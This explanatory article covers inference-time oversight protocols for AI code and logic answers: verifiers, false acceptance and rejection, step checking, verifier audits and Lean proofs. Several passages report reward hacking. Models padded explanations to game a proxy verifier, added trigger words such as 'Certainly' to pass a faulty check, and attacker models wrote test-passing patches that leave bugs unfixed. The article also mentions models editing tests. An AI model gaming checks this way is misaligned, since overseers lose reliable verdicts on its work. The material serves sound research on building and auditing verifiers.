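# Checking AI answers to code and logic tasks at inference time, with and without verifiable intermediate steps

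## What an oversight protocol consists of

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for deciding whether an AI system's output reaches the people who would rely on it. These systems are mostly large language models, which produce text one small unit (a token) at a time and now write software, prove theorems and solve logic problems. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, so a user who cannot do the task alone has little basis for telling them apart. The protocol's check runs at inference time (also called test time), when a trained model is producing answers, rather than during training.

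Much of the research on such checks falls under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that the term covers two goals, finding a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and finding a mechanism that catches false or harmful outputs while the model is in use. An inference-time protocol serves the second goal by filtering the model's outputs without changing the model.

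### From a prompt to an accepted answer

A small puzzle is enough to show the parts. Ana, Ben, Carla and David ran a race with no ties, and a user asks a model for the order in which they finished, given four clues:

1. Ana finished ahead of Ben.
2. Carla finished immediately after Ben.
3. David did not finish last.
4. Ana did not finish second.

Of the 24 possible orders, only Ana, David, Ben, Carla fits all four clues. These clues are the specification, the explicit conditions that a correct output must satisfy.

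The model first produces a trace, which consists of its reasoning text, its tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a code interpreter) and their results. Then it gives its answer. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a trace as a string of tokens that divides into steps. Everything up to step *k* is a partial trace, and a check can run on it before the model has finished.

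A verifier examines the answer, the trace or both. It can be a program that tests each clue, a second model acting as judge, or a person reading the solution. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the general form, in which one or more provers and a verifier exchange messages in a prescribed order and the verifier then outputs a decision. The race puzzle needs one prover and one message. Other protocols need more. In consultancy, for example, the model defends its answer to a judge, and in debate a second model can dispute it. The paper studies a side effect of longer exchanges. A prover can often choose among several arguments that all lead to the correct decision, and its choice affects what else the verifier learns, so a correct decision doesn't guarantee that the rest of the conversation was sound.

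The last part of the protocol is a rule that turns the verdict into an action. The protocol can accept the answer, reject it, send it back for a retry, escalate it to a person, or abstain, which means returning no answer because none passed the check. The rule must also cover cases where the verifier cannot tell. A verifier with only two verdicts cannot express this, so *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) adds a third verdict, "defer", for steps that the available observations neither support nor contradict. In *interwhen*, each rule returns true, false or unknown. If a program catches a violation, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times, after which the system outputs "No solution".

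*FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents that work on financial tasks, has an unusually explicit decision rule. It accepts only if every required check passes. It rejects only if a check proves a violation, and it attaches the evidence. Otherwise it abstains, including when no check applies. A failure reported by a learned model can lead only to abstention, not rejection, because only a deterministic check can prove a violation.

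### Checking the answer or checking the steps

A verifier can check only the final answer or check each step of the reasoning. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) call these outcome verification and process verification in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. Many papers call a trained step verifier a process reward model.

The two checks can disagree about the same solution. Suppose the trace for the race contains the line "David did not finish last, so he finished second." The inference is invalid, since David could have come first or third, but putting him second happens to lead to the correct order. A final-answer check accepts the solution, while a step check stops at the invalid line.

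The bad line does no harm in this puzzle, because an order that satisfies all four clues is correct however the model found it. The trace matters more when the answer can't be checked by itself. If the user had asked whether the clues leave exactly one possible order, a verifier could test almost nothing in the answer "yes" and would instead examine the case-by-case argument in the trace. Some tasks also set conditions on the process. Bhat and colleagues describe a customer-service task in which an agent must carry out certain checks before it changes a customer's mobile data plan. The agent can skip the checks and still make the right change, and a score based on the outcome will not show the omission.

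In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the general case against relying on final answers. A model can reach a correct answer from memory or by a shortcut, and the answer alone does little to show how the model reached it. They propose judging traces by validity, meaning that each step follows from what precedes it, and faithfulness, meaning that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. An ordinary step check tests validity, which is enough for accepting a proof, since a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model produced it. Validity may not be enough for predicting how the model will behave on the next task.

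*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes how a step verifier runs. The verifier receives the problem and the first step and answers yes or no, then receives the problem and the first two steps, and so on through the trace. It accepts the trace if every answer is yes, and otherwise reports the position of the first no. The definition doesn't constrain the verifier's answers after a faulty step, because there is no useful answer to whether a step follows from a false premise. It also doesn't require progress, so a trace made up entirely of true remarks about the race passes even if it never arrives at an order.

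### False acceptance and false rejection

Suppose someone writing a verifier for the race puzzle overlooked clue 4, so the program tests only clues 1, 2 and 3. A model proposes the order David, Ana, Ben, Carla. The verifier accepts it because Ana is ahead of Ben, Carla comes right after Ben, and David is not last. But Ana is second, which clue 4 forbids. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is called a false acceptance.

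A false rejection is a correct output that the verifier rejects. The three-clue program never produces one, because the correct order satisfies all the clues, including any three of them. Rigid comparison is a common cause in other verifiers. V and colleagues give the example of a rule-based verifier that fails to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer.

A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all correct outputs. The three-clue program is complete but not sound. Neither property is enough on its own, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

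A verifier's error rate depends on which answers are in the denominator. The three-clue program accepts one of the 23 wrong orders, a false acceptance rate of about 4 percent. But it accepts only two orders in total, so if the model guesses at random, half of the answers that pass are wrong. A user with an accepted answer needs the second figure, which depends on the model as much as on the verifier. The false acceptance rate can also change with the model. The program would accept far more than 4 percent of the wrong answers from a model that handles the first three clues well but tends to forget the fourth.

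Balcan and colleagues call accepting an incorrect step a soundness error and flagging a correct one a completeness error. They treat soundness errors as more serious. The model builds on a wrong step once it has passed, whereas flagging a correct step often leads only to another attempt. Completeness errors matter more when each attempt takes substantial resources or when rejections send work to an overloaded human reviewer.

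Terminology varies from paper to paper. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses "false accept rate" and "false reject rate", while others use "false positives" and "false negatives". In formal logic, a proof system is sound if every provable statement is true and complete if every true statement is provable. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, warn readers not to confuse that usage with theirs. They also distinguish stepwise soundness, which requires the verifier to stop a trace at its first departure from a correct solution, from overall soundness, which requires only that no incorrect trace gets through to the end. *interwhen* uses "completeness" to mean that every rule in a written policy has a verifier that encodes it.

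### The same verdicts as training rewards

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts in training, by rewarding the model for outputs that the verifier accepts. The verifier may be the same program in both uses, but its mistakes have different consequences. At inference time, a false acceptance gives someone one wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that a false acceptance in training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection merely withholds reward from a good answer.

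A verifier used in training also has to withstand optimisation against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances must track the truth, running it must take much less work than producing a candidate, and a generator trained against it must not be able to systematically earn reward for false claims. The paper claims that only formally grounded domains have such verifiers, and gives proof-checking programs, program execution and the rules of games as examples. Human raters and model judges can meet the first two requirements reasonably well but still fail under enough optimisation, because training steers the generator towards whatever they wrongly accept.

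Allowing retries creates a milder form of the same pressure at inference time. Suppose a model guesses race orders at random and its answers are checked by the verifier that ignores clue 4. If the model gets one attempt and abstains after a rejection, the user receives the wrong order once in 24 tries. If it keeps guessing until an order passes, the user receives the wrong order half the time, even though the verifier is the same. The 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues gives another reason for caution. A model that revises a rejected step may produce traces unlike those used to measure the verifier's error rate, and that rate is then little evidence of how often the verifier errs on the new traces.

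### Why checking can be easier than solving

A protocol is worth having only if checking an answer takes less work or is more reliable than doing the task again, which is often the case. To check a filled-in Sudoku, one confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once and that the printed digits are still in place, whereas filling in the grid can take many false starts. Confirming that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes one multiplication, but someone who divides by each prime in turn, starting from 2, reaches 89 only on the 24th attempt. For much larger numbers the difference is so great that RSA encryption relies on it, an example that *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses to make the same point.

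Solving can be harder than checking because it can require a search through many candidates. Any verifier can be used as a solver by testing candidates one at a time, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes, so the two tasks differ in how many candidates must be tested. Four runners can finish in 24 orders and ten can finish in 3,628,800, but testing one order against four clues takes hardly any longer with ten runners than with four. Whether a clever method can always avoid this kind of search is in essence the P versus NP question, which remains open. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, which is a stronger claim than has been proved. Most computer scientists believe that generating is harder, but the standard arguments depend on unproved assumptions.

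Checking steps can, in principle, shrink the search for a solution. Suppose a solution has *T* steps, with *S* options at each, and a verifier accepts a step only if it lies on the one correct path. A solver can then try options at each step until one passes, finishing after at most *T* × *S* checks, while searching over whole solutions could take *S* to the power *T*. Balcan and colleagues use this argument in their 2025 paper to show that such a strong verifier is practically a solver. Most step verifiers are weaker and confirm only that a step is valid, not that it leads to a solution.

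Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes that the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to compute, and that an essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. An answer key, or a set of tests that covers a program's behaviour well, can make a slow check quick, but someone has to prepare it first.

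### The generator-verifier gap

The generator-verifier gap measures the advantage of checking for a particular model. It is the model's accuracy in judging answers minus its accuracy in producing them. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 puzzles and correctly judges 75 out of 100 proposed solutions, half of them wrong. Its gap is 35 percentage points.

Part of that gap is due to chance, since random guessing would judge about 50 correctly and solve almost none. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract from the judging score whatever a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict, which leaves 25 points in the example. If only one proposed solution in ten were wrong, a verifier that accepted everything would score 90, and a useful one would have to score higher. The score also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Rejecting "London" as the capital of France shows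 more skill than rejecting "Banana".

The gap compares a model with itself, so it does not measure whether a weaker model can check a stronger one, which is the situation many protocols are designed for.

The name also refers to other quantities. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a "generation-verification gap" as the improvement that comes from filtering or reweighting a generator's outputs by a verifier's scores, so a large value is good. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for the chance that at least one of several answers is correct minus the chance that the verifier picks a correct one. A large value is bad in this case, because it means the verifier often fails to pick a correct answer when one is available.

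### Why researchers test protocols on code and logic

Measuring how often a protocol errs requires comparing its verdicts with correct ones. A source of correct verdicts is called an oracle, and code and logic tasks often come with one. A programming problem may have a hidden set of tests. A puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract reasoning tasks on coloured grids, has a hidden target grid that a correct submission must match exactly. For some mathematics, the oracle is a proof assistant, in which a small trusted program checks a formally written proof.

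The experimenter runs the protocol without showing the verifier the oracle's verdict, then compares the two verdicts and counts the false acceptances and false rejections. The oracle is hidden because the experiment stands in for situations where no reliable oracle exists, since if one did, the sensible protocol would be to consult it. Elasky and colleagues describe code and logic as calibrated testbeds, hard enough that weak judges often fail and structured enough that the experimenter can audit their verdicts.

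Even with an oracle, a poorly chosen metric can give a high score to a protocol that provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine such a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge accepts every answer the model gives. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the judge is too. Elasky and colleagues guard against this with macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. The OpenTrust judge's macro-F1 would be only about 0.47, because it never identifies a wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much better a model does when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. Under OpenTrust it does equally well either way, so the score is zero.

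Both measures require someone to know the correct answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that a mechanism might do well in such experiments only because the domain has a ground truth. Elasky and colleagues treat it as an open hypothesis that their findings apply to work that is harder to check.

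## Deciding whether a task can be checked step by step

Anyone setting up an oversight protocol has to decide early on whether to check the model's steps or only its answer. A step check takes effort to build, and on an unsuitable task it can reject good answers without catching many bad ones. Papers that build step checks make assumptions about the task, sometimes only in a footnote. Put together, these assumptions come to five conditions:

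1. A specification says what a correct output is.
2. The verifier can read the intermediate state off the model's output.
3. The verifier decides whether that state is acceptable, with known error rates.
4. A failed step counts against the answer.
5. The model can alter neither the verifier nor what the verifier reads.

This list takes requirements from different papers and orders them by what a designer needs first; it is not an established standard. A designer needs a specification of what matters before choosing which state to read, and needs a state for the verifier to judge before measuring the verifier's errors.

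*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a different list, of five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verifier's result correlates closely with solution quality, and the verifier can rank solutions by how good they are. The first property corresponds roughly to the condition on specifications, and the fourth to the condition on error rates. Speed matters more in training, where a verifier may run millions of times, than for a team that checks a few software changes a day. The list doesn't include intermediate steps or tampering.

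### What goes wrong when a condition fails

A verifier can enforce only rules that someone has written down. Bhat and colleagues had a model turn the written policy of a telecoms benchmark into verifiers, which then checked an AI customer-service agent. The policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB, so an agent that added 1 GB would pass the check but fail the task. With verifiers built from the policy alone, the agent succeeded on 42 percent of tasks. Success rose to 71 percent after the researchers examined traces from ten training tasks and added the rules they found missing.

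Vague rules cause the opposite error. A safety benchmark in the same study includes a warning against calling tools before the agent has the necessary information, but doesn't define "necessary". The resulting verifiers blocked too much, and the agent's helpfulness score on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98 to 95 percent.

The condition on readable state is easiest to meet when the output has a fixed form. A tool call has a name and arguments, which an ordinary parser can read. In the race puzzle, the state might be "Ana first, David not last", which has to be converted into data before a program can test it. For such free text, Bhat and colleagues prompt a copy of the reasoning model to report the state so far. On maze puzzles, 5 of about 12,000 extracted states were wrong and 15 were missing. The tool-call parser made no errors on 14,587 calls.

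Extraction errors undermine even a perfect verifier. If the extraction is wrong, the verifier checks something the model never wrote. If it is missing, the verifier returns "unknown" and the model continues unchecked, so a protocol should count how often this happens. The maze figures also come from a favourable case, because a position and a number of turns are much easier to report than the state of a long argument.

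Once the verifier has a state, it must be able to judge that state. Balcan and colleagues assume that a step can be judged using only the problem and the steps before it. This assumption suits a deduction better than a programmer's choice of data structure, which may look fine until a later requirement makes it unworkable.

A checker's error rate can also vary between steps of the same trace. *VeryTrace* runs the arithmetic in calculation steps and compares the results, but sends deductions and assumptions to a language model, which judges whether each deduction follows from its stated premises. A single error rate for the whole trace would obscure the difference between the nearly exact arithmetic check and the fallible language model. Programs can miss errors too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) checks synthetic arithmetic problems with a program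 that confirms which quantities a step uses and whether its arithmetic is right. The program doesn't check whether the step used the right operation, such as addition rather than multiplication, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

A verifier's overall error rate can hide its most damaging errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using verifiers with deliberate faults. One verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format. The model learned to avoid that format, and training only slowed. Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model added the word and stopped improving early, though its reasoning stayed mostly correct. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's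 error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur. Retries at inference time similarly favor outputs that the verifier accepts, so an auditor should record what kinds of wrong output pass as well as how many.

The condition that a failed step counts against the answer may not hold when a model corrects itself. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang et al., 2026) defines a chain of reasoning as correct if and only if every step is correct, but its main analysis leaves out self-correction, which is common in current models. A trace for the race might read: "Put Ben second. Then Carla is third and David is last, which breaks clue 3. So Ben is third." A verifier that stops at "David is last" rejects sound reasoning. For such cases, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake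 or starts a new, error-free approach.

A model can make a mistake, leave it uncorrected, and still reach a correct answer. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues tried, 31.6 percent of their small models' correct answers came with invalid traces. Rejecting such an output makes sense if the user wants a proof, but it discards a correct answer if the user wants only the number.

The remaining problem is that the model may tamper with what the verifier reads, and telling it not to is weak protection. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, removed a line telling the model not to edit tests and instead has the verifier revert any such edits before grading. The verifier has to read the model's output, but the specification and the tool results can come from places where the model can't write. In the telecoms system, for instance, the verifier takes a customer's phone number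 from the customer's own message. In the maze experiments, by contrast, the model under test reports its own state, and the low extraction error rate comes from a model with no evident reason to misreport it.

### Six tasks compared

The table applies the conditions to six tasks.

| Task | Specification | State the verifier can read | Verdict on that state | Does a failed step count against the answer? | What the model must not alter |
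|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem in Lean | The formal statement | Goals left to prove | The kernel decides, with very rare errors | Yes, the proof fails | The statement and the permitted axioms |
| Function with a full specification | Formal conditions on inputs and results | Claims to prove about parts of the code | A prover confirms a claim or gives up | The function is unproved, but may be right | The specification |
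| Function with unit tests | Examples of correct behaviour | Usually only the finished function | A test run, with error rates that vary by test suite | Yes, if the test is right | The tests and the program that runs them |
| Clue-based logic puzzle | The clues | Positions assigned so far | A program decides exactly | Yes, unless the model withdraws the step | The encoded clues |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzle | Example grids, plus a hidden target | A proposed rule, if written as a program | Exact on the examples, unknown on the target | The rule is wrong, but the grid may be right by luck | The examples and the comparison program |
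| Open-ended design document | None that everyone accepts | Single claims and calculations | A person or model judges, usually with unknown error rates | Often not | The evidence the judge consults |

The Lean theorem and the logic puzzle meet all five conditions if the formal statement or the encoded clues express what the user meant. The function with a full specification can come close to meeting them, but only if the verifier uses the specification. On Verina, a benchmark of programs and specifications in Lean, Bhat and colleagues check only that the code compiles, so a function that compiles but computes the wrong thing passes.

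The ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is an intermediate case because a rule can be checked against the examples, but passing is only weak evidence that it gives the right answer for the test grid. Suppose that in every example the largest shape turns red and is also the furthest left. "Recolour the largest shape" and "recolour the leftmost shape" both reproduce the examples. If the largest and leftmost shapes differ in the test grid, at most one of the rules gives the right answer, and checking them against the examples doesn't show which. The check is still worthwhile because it eliminates many bad rules with very little computation.

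A protocol can usefully check individual calculations and factual claims in the design document. Passing those checks shouldn't count as acceptance of the design, since a document can contain only true statements and still propose the wrong system.

### Auditing a verifier

An audit counts a verifier's errors on a sample of outputs whose correct verdicts are known. The sample needs to be large and include many wrong outputs, some of them errors that a capable model might make. An auditor who finds no false acceptances among 300 wrong outputs can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the false acceptance rate is below about 1 percent. If a protocol has both a critic and a judge, each needs its own audit.

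Random wrong outputs may miss the weaknesses that a model would find, so some auditors attack the verifier deliberately. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs and test suites grade the fixes. An attacking model received the bug report, the tests that the fix had to pass and part of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. A probe program then ran the passing patches and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs per task. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8 percent.

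These figures may include acceptable patches, because a patch can differ from the reference on an input that the bug report never mentions, where more than one behaviour may be acceptable. When only inputs that the bug report describes are counted, the rates were 8.2 and 21.8 percent. Without the comparison with the reference fix, Rajan would have counted three more tasks in the Claude Sonnet 4 run, where the attacker had reproduced the correct fix. The rate more than doubled with a better attacker, so an audit with a weak attacker gives little evidence of how reliable the same tests will be against a stronger model.

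### Selection error, optimism and pessimism

Some verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and a protocol can use the scores to choose among several outputs. The relevant measure is then selection error, the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two outputs. A tie counts as half an error, as if the protocol chose at random.

In the five pairs below, output A is always better than output B, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

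| Pair | True score of A | True score of B | Verifier's score for A | Verifier's score for B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The errors add up to 1.5, so the selection error is 1.5 / 5 = 0.30. A perfect verifier would score 0, and choosing at random would score 0.5.

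The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic. Here the ten differences add up to 1.8, so the gap is +0.18 and this verifier is optimistic.

The two measures are independent. If the verifier scored every output 0.3 lower, its gap would be −0.12, but its selection error would still be 0.30 because the ranking would not change. With a fixed pass mark, though, the shift would greatly change which outputs pass. Suppose an output deserves to pass if its true score is at least 0.7, as is the case for four of the ten. The original verifier passes eight outputs, four of them wrongly. The shifted verifier passes three, two of them wrongly, and rejects three that deserved to pass.

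### Testing verifiers against an exact oracle

Most audits compare a verifier with another imperfect source, such as a reference fix or a human label. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough that the right score can be computed exactly. A model explains the decisions of an authorisation policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls. Each decision depends on ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. These features combine into 124,416 possible contexts, few enough for a program to try them all.

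For every decision, the program finds each minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but only if every feature in the set is included. Suppose the only such reason for blocking a request is that an intern (role) is sending it to a public website (destination). An explanation that cites both role and destination, plus four irrelevant features, has full recall because it covers the whole reason, but its precision is 2/6. The exact score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.5. The researchers subtract penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

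They then built seven kinds of faulty verifier. The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision, but not the reasons given for it. The sufficiency proxy checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it doesn't penalise padding. The recall-only verifier doesn't penalise padding either, because it doesn't measure precision. Of the next three, one misreads citations at random, another confuses related features, and a third uses a policy with a missing rule. The last uses a language model to pick out the citations.

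To audit these verifiers, the researchers built a probe grid of test explanations for 60 contexts, using templates to fix which features each explanation cited. Some explanations cited a minimal sufficient reason, half of one, every feature, or only irrelevant features. Others gave the decision with no reason, or the wrong decision. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The sufficiency proxy had an error of 0.208, because it ranked explanations that cited every feature above precise ones.

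A verifier can have a low selection error and still make many wrong decisions. Deleting one particular rule changed the policy's decision in 10.1 percent of the 124,416 contexts, but the missing-rule verifier's selection error was only 0.042, about the same as for a verifier that misreads 5 percent of the features. It still ranked most explanations correctly, but if it were used to approve or block tool calls, it would be wrong in about one context in ten. An auditor without the complete policy could not have detected this. For a protocol that accepts or rejects single outputs, false acceptance and false rejection rates matter more than selection error.

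### What happened in training

The researchers next trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, against each verifier for 150 steps and measured its exact score on policies it had not trained on. Its score before training was 0.731. The selection errors below differ slightly from those above because they come from a second audit, which used the same family of policies as the training runs. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

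| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Sign of the gap | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
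| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
| Policy with a missing rule | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

When trained against the sufficiency proxy, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the proxy score rose to 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and still received the maximum proxy score. Training against the recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.

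The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got the same score. This left the model with nothing to learn from on 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading weakened the training signal without rewarding any particular kind of error. The missing-rule verifiers, each lacking one rule from every policy, did little or no harm, and the same was true of the language model in its single run.

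Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with a formula, damage ≈ *β* × *s* × *u*. Damage is the loss in exact score compared with training on the exact verifier, *s* is the selection error, and *u* is the share of steps on which the verifier gave different scores to explanations of the same decision. The constant *β* was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, close to the measured 0.20, but it predicts only about half the damage from the outcome-only verifier. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs had finished, so the close match is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would have been.

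A replication with different software, and with a second model in some runs, supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The sufficiency proxy did harm in all ten new comparisons, seven of them by a clear margin, but the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, though the estimated ratio of 3.2 has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. An auditor can use the sign and the selection error as a warning, but can't calculate the expected harm from the formula.

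The study is also narrow, since it covered only explanations of authorisation policies and trained no model with more than about 4 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the audit on 14 public policies, where the outcome-only verifier again did about as well as chance, with a selection error of 0.488. Training on those policies was inconclusive because the model already explained them fairly well.

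The researchers recommend a pessimistic verifier when a developer has to choose, but their evidence comes from training. The trade-off is different when a protocol only filters outputs, because a pessimistic verifier with a fixed pass mark may reject correct answers that users need.

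## Accepting code and theorems on a formal proof

Arunkumar and colleagues could give explanations exact scores because a program could try all 124,416 contexts. A formal proof can be just as exact about a claim with infinitely many cases, such as one about every possible list of numbers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean or Rocq.

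### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The user begins with a statement in the proof assistant's formal language. This small Lean example states that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. Its proof is unfinished.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · sorry
```

The first line is the statement, in which `h` names the assumption that *p* and *q* hold. The indented lines are the proof. Each one is a tactic, a command that carries out one or more inferences. After every tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the goals still to prove.

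| Line | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | *q* ∧ *p* |
| `constructor` | Splits "both" into two separate goals | *q*, *p* |
| `exact h.2` | Proves *q* from the second half of `h` | *p* |
| `sorry` | Closes the goal without proving it | None, but Lean gives a warning |

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal, true or false. Replacing `sorry` with `exact h.1` would complete the proof in the example.

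Placeholders make partial work easy to audit. A model that has proved 40 of the 41 lemmas in a long argument can put `sorry` in place of the last proof, and Lean will check everything else. A reviewer then knows exactly which claim is unchecked. That claim may be false, in which case the other 40 lemmas may be of no use.

Tactics can be large, complicated programs, and some have bugs, but they don't decide whether a proof is valid. They build a proof term, a complete record of the argument, which a much smaller program called the kernel checks. In his slides *Lean*, de Moura, the system's original developer, gives this as the main reason to trust it: users need to trust the kernel but not the automation that produced the proof.

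This design suits language models, which often produce plausible nonsense. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that hallucinations do little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the race puzzle, retries made the faulty three-clue verifier much less reliable. Retries are far safer with a sound kernel, which never accepts an invalid proof, however many attempts the model makes. They do give the model more chances to exploit a badly written statement or a bug in the kernel, so a careful acceptance procedure includes checking the statement and the kernel.

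The kernel rejects faulty proofs of true theorems as well as all proofs of false ones, so a user learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. FinVerify's decision rule suits this case because the protocol abstains if the model fails to produce a valid proof, and rejects a claim only when given a proof that the claim is false.

### A specification that is too weak

To get code accepted on a formal proof, a model writes the program and a proof that the program meets its specification. The proof is only as useful as that specification. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but the user's specification requires only that the result be in increasing order. The following function meets that specification.

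```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) := by
  simp [sort]
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem requires every number in the result to be no larger than the numbers after it, and an empty list has no numbers to violate this. The function is useless, but the proof is valid and the kernel correctly accepts it.

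The obvious repair is to require the result to have the same elements as the input. But "the same elements" could mean either that the same values occur in both lists or that each value also occurs the same number of times. The table shows how three versions of the specification treat possible results for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Result | Ordered | Ordered, same values | Ordered, same values equally often |
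|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| [1, 3] | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| [3, 1, 3] | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| [1, 3, 3] | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only the last version excludes every wrong result. In Lean, the extra condition is `List.Perm (sort xs) xs`, which requires the result to be a rearrangement of the input. For any list of numbers, exactly one result then meets the specification. The specification still doesn't limit running time, so a function that tries every order until it finds a sorted one would pass.

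A table like this is also a quick way to test a specification before anyone attempts a proof. The reviewer writes down a few wrong results, including trivial ones such as an empty list or an unchanged input, and checks that the specification rejects them all.

Scores on benchmarks of verified code depend on who writes the specification. Verina, the Lean benchmark that Bhat and colleagues used, can test a model separately on writing code, specifications and proofs. A high proof score on specifications written by experts is no evidence that the model would write adequate specifications itself.

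When an AI model writes the specification, the formal model of the program and the proof, it can make the same mistake in all three. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had an AI model formalise an existing software kit. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they argue that it doesn't yet settle whether the code is correct, because someone still has to judge the specification and the assumptions in the formal model.

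### Four questions to ask before accepting a proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes a procedure for judging claims that Lean has checked a theorem. His post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), followed OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. A reader should ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
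2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the permitted axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept the proof?

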